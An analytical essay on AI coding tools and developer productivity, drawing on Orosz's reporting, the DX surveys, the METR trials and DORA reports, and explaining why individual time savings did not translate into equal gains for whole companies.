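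By April 2026, some employers were doing more than encouraging AI use. In his conversation with swyx, Orosz described "token maxing", where staff deliberately increase their AI use. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure and bill usage.) Managers at Meta told him that token counts were one of many data points available in performance reviews. He believed Salesforce had a minimum monthly AI spend of about $175 per person. Some engineers asked an agent to summarise documentation they could have read themselves, even when its answers were poor, and people at Microsoft told him that colleagues were running agents to "build junk".

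These accounts don't show how common the practice was, but they do show why high usage doesn't prove that engineers find a tool valuable. In a survey of 591 engineering leaders for LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), 57% called token usage metrics ineffective. Thomas Ptacek's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, an essay Ronacher had recommended, attacks AI sceptics but still calls executives' orders to use LLMs "bad strategy".

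Orosz understood why leaders pushed developers to use the tools anyway. They thought that wasteful use was better than none and that some engineers would probably find something worthwhile. But a developer who has to meet a quota learns less about whether the tool helps than one who is free to stop using it.

### Orosz changes his mind

Like many others, Orosz doubted Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, but he reconsidered over the winter break. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (2026), he describes giving mid-sized tasks to two new models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He prompted them, reviewed the code, made sure the tests passed and put a few hundred lines into production. He merged some changes from his phone while travelling. By January he had stopped writing code by hand,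 because leaving it to the model was faster.

Orosz wrote that Amodei's forecast "came to pass in December", when Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his contributions that month. This is too generous, because December was three months late and Cherny was one engineer working on his employer's own AI product. Orosz acknowledged that outsiders couldn't check the claim, but he trusted Cherny and had seen similar results himself.

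Other programmers' changes of mind are better evidence. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, also reversed his position because the models had improved, and Orosz noted that Hansson had no ties to an AI vendor. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, called AI coding tools overhyped in October but had thoroughly revised that view by 26 December. In June, Orosz had relied on veterans' accounts of what agents could do, and he now had his own experience as well, though he was still judging it by feel.

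He limited his estimate that AI could write 90% of his code to TypeScript and a few other widely used web technologies. The changes he made by phone were low-risk, and automated tests covered all the business logic. He expected AI to reach 90% first at young startups and on new projects, and thought some codebases would remain unsuitable. Steinberger, who was building new software, had stopped reading the code his agents produced, but Orosz said engineers would still need to read AI-generated code when extending mature software or when security mattered.

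In his blog post *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, Orosz admitted to a sense of loss, because coding well had taken him years to learn. A month later, at his own conference in San Francisco, he met an engineer who wrote low-level code in C and Assembly, the only person he spoke to there who had not yet come to rely on agents. The engineer still wrote most of the code by hand, though AI generated between a third and a half of it, and the share was rising.

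## How much time did the tools save, and why did companies gain less than individuals?

Orosz's interviews couldn't show how common AI use was or how much time it saved, so for both he relied on the unpublished survey of 38,000 developers by DX, the measurement company he had invested in. He told the London audience that half the developers at the median company used AI tools at least weekly, as did 62% at what he called "top" companies. In the article, he added that the median developer estimated saving about four hours a week.

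Orosz thought no developer tool had ever spread as quickly as AI tools had. GitHub Copilot had been generally available for three years and Cursor for two. But half of all developers still didn't use AI once a week. He assumed that many had tried it and decided against it, or that their employers hadn't paid for it.

If a developer finishes a 40-hour week's work in 36 hours and spends the other four on more of the same, output rises by about 11%. That is close to the 10% productivity increase that Google had already seen, according to an estimate its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. It is far below the tenfold increase in engineers' productivity that Sam Altman claimed, though he was talking about what AI could do.

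### The arithmetic of a working week

Orosz found four hours believable because developers spend much of their time on work other than coding. In a hypothetical 40-hour week with 12 hours of coding, a tool that doubled coding speed but sped up nothing else would save six hours. The same work would take 34 hours, so output would rise by about 18% (40/34 ≈ 1.18). Even if the tool wrote all the code instantly, the other 28 hours would remain, and output would rise by only about 43% (40/28 ≈ 1.43).

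In general, if coding takes a share p of the week and becomes s times as fast,

output multiple = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under this formula, no coding tool can make a developer ten times as productive unless coding takes up at least 90% of the week.

Twelve hours may even be too high an estimate of weekly coding time. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024. Coding took about 11% of their week, debugging 9%, code review 5%, and communication and meetings 12%. These shares are rough, because only 8% of invited developers gave complete answers and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push. But 11% of a 40-hour week is 4.4 hours, so developers like these could hardly save four hours on coding alone. Either much of the saving in DX's survey came from other work, or the respondents overestimated it.

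Agents make time savings on other work more likely because they can also test, debug and document. Suppose these tasks take another eight hours of the hypothetical week and the agent halves them too. The twenty hours of work it helps with now take ten, and output rises to 1.33 times its original level. If the developer then spends two extra hours checking the agent's work, output falls to 1.25 times the original level.

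The formula fits even less well when a developer runs several agents at once or leaves one working overnight, because work then continues without taking up the developer's time. It also depends on people doing the same mix of work as before, but Kent Beck advised trying things that had once seemed to take too much effort.

### Checking developers' estimates

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on the AI tools available from February to June 2025, around the time of Orosz's talk. It published the results in July, too late for him to use, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects.

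For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

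The setting made it hard for AI to help. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them well. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that their results don't mean AI was useless in other settings. They cite earlier experiments that found speedups of 21% and 56%, but those used artificial tasks. In the experiment with the larger speedup, developers built a very basic web server.

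The trial therefore can't show how much time DX's developers saved, but it does show that experienced people can be wrong about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down, even just after doing the work. DX's four-hour figure is better evidence that developers found the tools helpful than that they saved that much time.

Survey results also vary widely. Atlassian (2025) surveyed 3,500 developers and managers and reported that 68% of developers saved more than ten hours a week, while DX's median that year was about four. Atlassian asked about the entire working week, not only coding, which may explain part of the gap. A year later, InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reported that only 26% saved ten hours or more, even though the tools had improved a great deal. Perhaps developers had started to subtract the time they spent correcting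 AI output, or had forgotten how long the work used to take. The drop makes it hard to trust either figure as a measure of what the tools can do.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time a task took by 18% for ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers' swing from slower to faster looks too large to be chance alone, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and six of the original 16 developers did not return.

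METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One held back any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

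Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks, the experiment shows no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a later analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), supports METR's explanation. It estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back these tasks more often than others, the average would understate the speedup. METR also had trouble measuring how long tasks took, because people often worked on something else while an agent was running.

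METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people may be tempted to use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed one.

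METR suspected that even the value estimates were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to be wary of tenfold claims based on personal impressions, including Peter Steinberger's.

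### From one developer to a whole company

Laura Tacho, then DX's chief technology officer, told Orosz that the tools were "great for the individual developer" but "not yet that good at the organizational level". Orosz agreed. He argued that faster coding doesn't deliver software faster unless a company also reviews, tests and releases more, and that some steps, such as planning and gathering customer feedback, simply take time.

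Suppose an engineer spends two days writing a new checkout page. A colleague reviews it a day later, and testing takes another half day. The company releases software once a week, so the finished page waits two and a half working days on average. The team then needs ten working days of customer use to find out whether the page works better than the old one. The whole process takes 16 working days. If an agent halves the writing time, the process takes 15 days, so the company learns the result only about 6% sooner.

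A second problem is that reviewers may not keep up with the extra code. If a team's reviewers can handle 20 changes a week and its engineers start to write 25, the reviewers can work longer hours, read less carefully or let the queue grow by five changes a week. Delays also feel worse when the code was quick to write. In *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, Reock quotes Rafe Colburn, the product and technology chief at the online marketplace Etsy, who said that waiting for a reviewer was tolerable when a pull request took two days to write but "feels unbearable" when it takes ten minutes.

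Companies can address these bottlenecks. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify responded to the increase by changing how it tests software, monitors it and reverses bad releases. Dropbox has agents rate the risk of each change, which helps reviewers decide where to look closely.

Not every company has managed this. In *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, Powell and Schmitt (2026) examined more than 28 million automated build and test runs on CircleCI, their employer's service. Average throughput had risen by 59%, but almost all of the increase came from the top teams. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google's software delivery research programme, DORA, calls AI an "amplifier" of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, and says individual gains are often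 "lost to downstream chaos" where the surrounding system is poor.

According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's newer report, from May 2026, describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months before output climbs. That dip could explain a disappointing first quarter, but it is too short to explain a year of weak results.

### DX's later figures

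DX put AI adoption among its customers at 91% in the last quarter of 2025. That figure includes people who use AI less than once a week, so it isn't directly comparable with the talk's 50%. Developers reported saving about two hours a week in late 2024, an average of 3.6 hours in late 2025, and 3.9 in early 2026.

The summary of Reock's report puts the average time saved in the second quarter of 2026 at more than six hours. But the body attributes savings of that size to heavy users, and the report ends with an estimate of four to six hours for developers in general, which seems safer to use.

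The number of changes grew faster. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the median rose 37%, from 1.42 to 1.94 merged pull requests per engineer per week. DX weights this count by the complexity of each change. The hours saved can't account for the increase, because if developers went from saving 3.6 hours a week to saving six, they would have time for only about 7% more work.

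Some of the rest may come from agents working in parallel. Some may be padding, because pull requests nearly doubled in size over the same period, and Reock suspects verbose code and over-engineered solutions. DX's weighting is meant to reflect effort, but a needlessly complex change could score higher than a simple one that does the same job.

DX's own longer study found a far smaller gain. Noda's *AI and engineering velocity* followed more than 400 companies from November 2024 to February 2026. AI use rose by an average of 65%, while the median company's unweighted count of pull requests rose by 7.76%. The study excluded companies with 100 engineers or fewer, and Reock found the highest output per engineer at small companies. It also ended before the spring of 2026, when the weighted count was climbing quickly. The two results can both be right, but they leave it very uncertain how much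 more companies were getting done.

It is also unclear where the saved time went. The researcher Brian Houck found that developers produced about 40% more pull requests per hour of hands-on coding but only 5–15% more in total. In *AI productivity gains*, Noda, who runs DX, discussed this with Houck and suggested that people spread the time they save across everything they do. Houck's research found that coding takes 14% of the week, so only about 34 minutes of every four saved hours would go back into coding. Developers may also spend the time supervising agents or waiting for them.

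Developers spent about 58% of their time on new features in mid-2026, compared with 57% a year earlier. Reock takes this as a sign that saved time isn't turning into innovation, but the share would also stay flat if AI sped up new features and maintenance equally, even though the company would ship more of both. That doesn't as easily explain why developers' own view of how fast they delivered was just as flat. Meanwhile, the median company's quarterly spending on AI rose from about $1,500 to $44,000.

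Developers also became 6.1% less confident that their changes wouldn't break anything, even though they found code 3.8% easier to understand and modify. Larger pull requests are a likely reason, since they are harder to review and undo.

DX sells the kind of measurement that its reports recommend, and its sample consists of companies that already pay for it, which may be better run than most. With more than 90% of developers using AI, Reock no longer has a group of non-users to compare them with. The 37% therefore includes the effects of every other change in the past year, including any pressure from managers to merge more code.

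The averages hide large differences between companies. At Orosz's conference in February 2026, Tacho, who had by then left DX, said that customer-facing incidents had doubled at some organisations and halved at others (Orosz published the remarks). She thought AI had made healthy organisations better and dysfunctional ones "dysfunctional faster". This is plausible, but testing it would require rating the companies before they adopted AI, because otherwise "healthy" may just describe the ones where things went well.

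Reock's figures for failed changes show a similar spread. Some companies' failure rates rose or fell by as much as three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. Reock had seen swings like this before AI, but they have grown.
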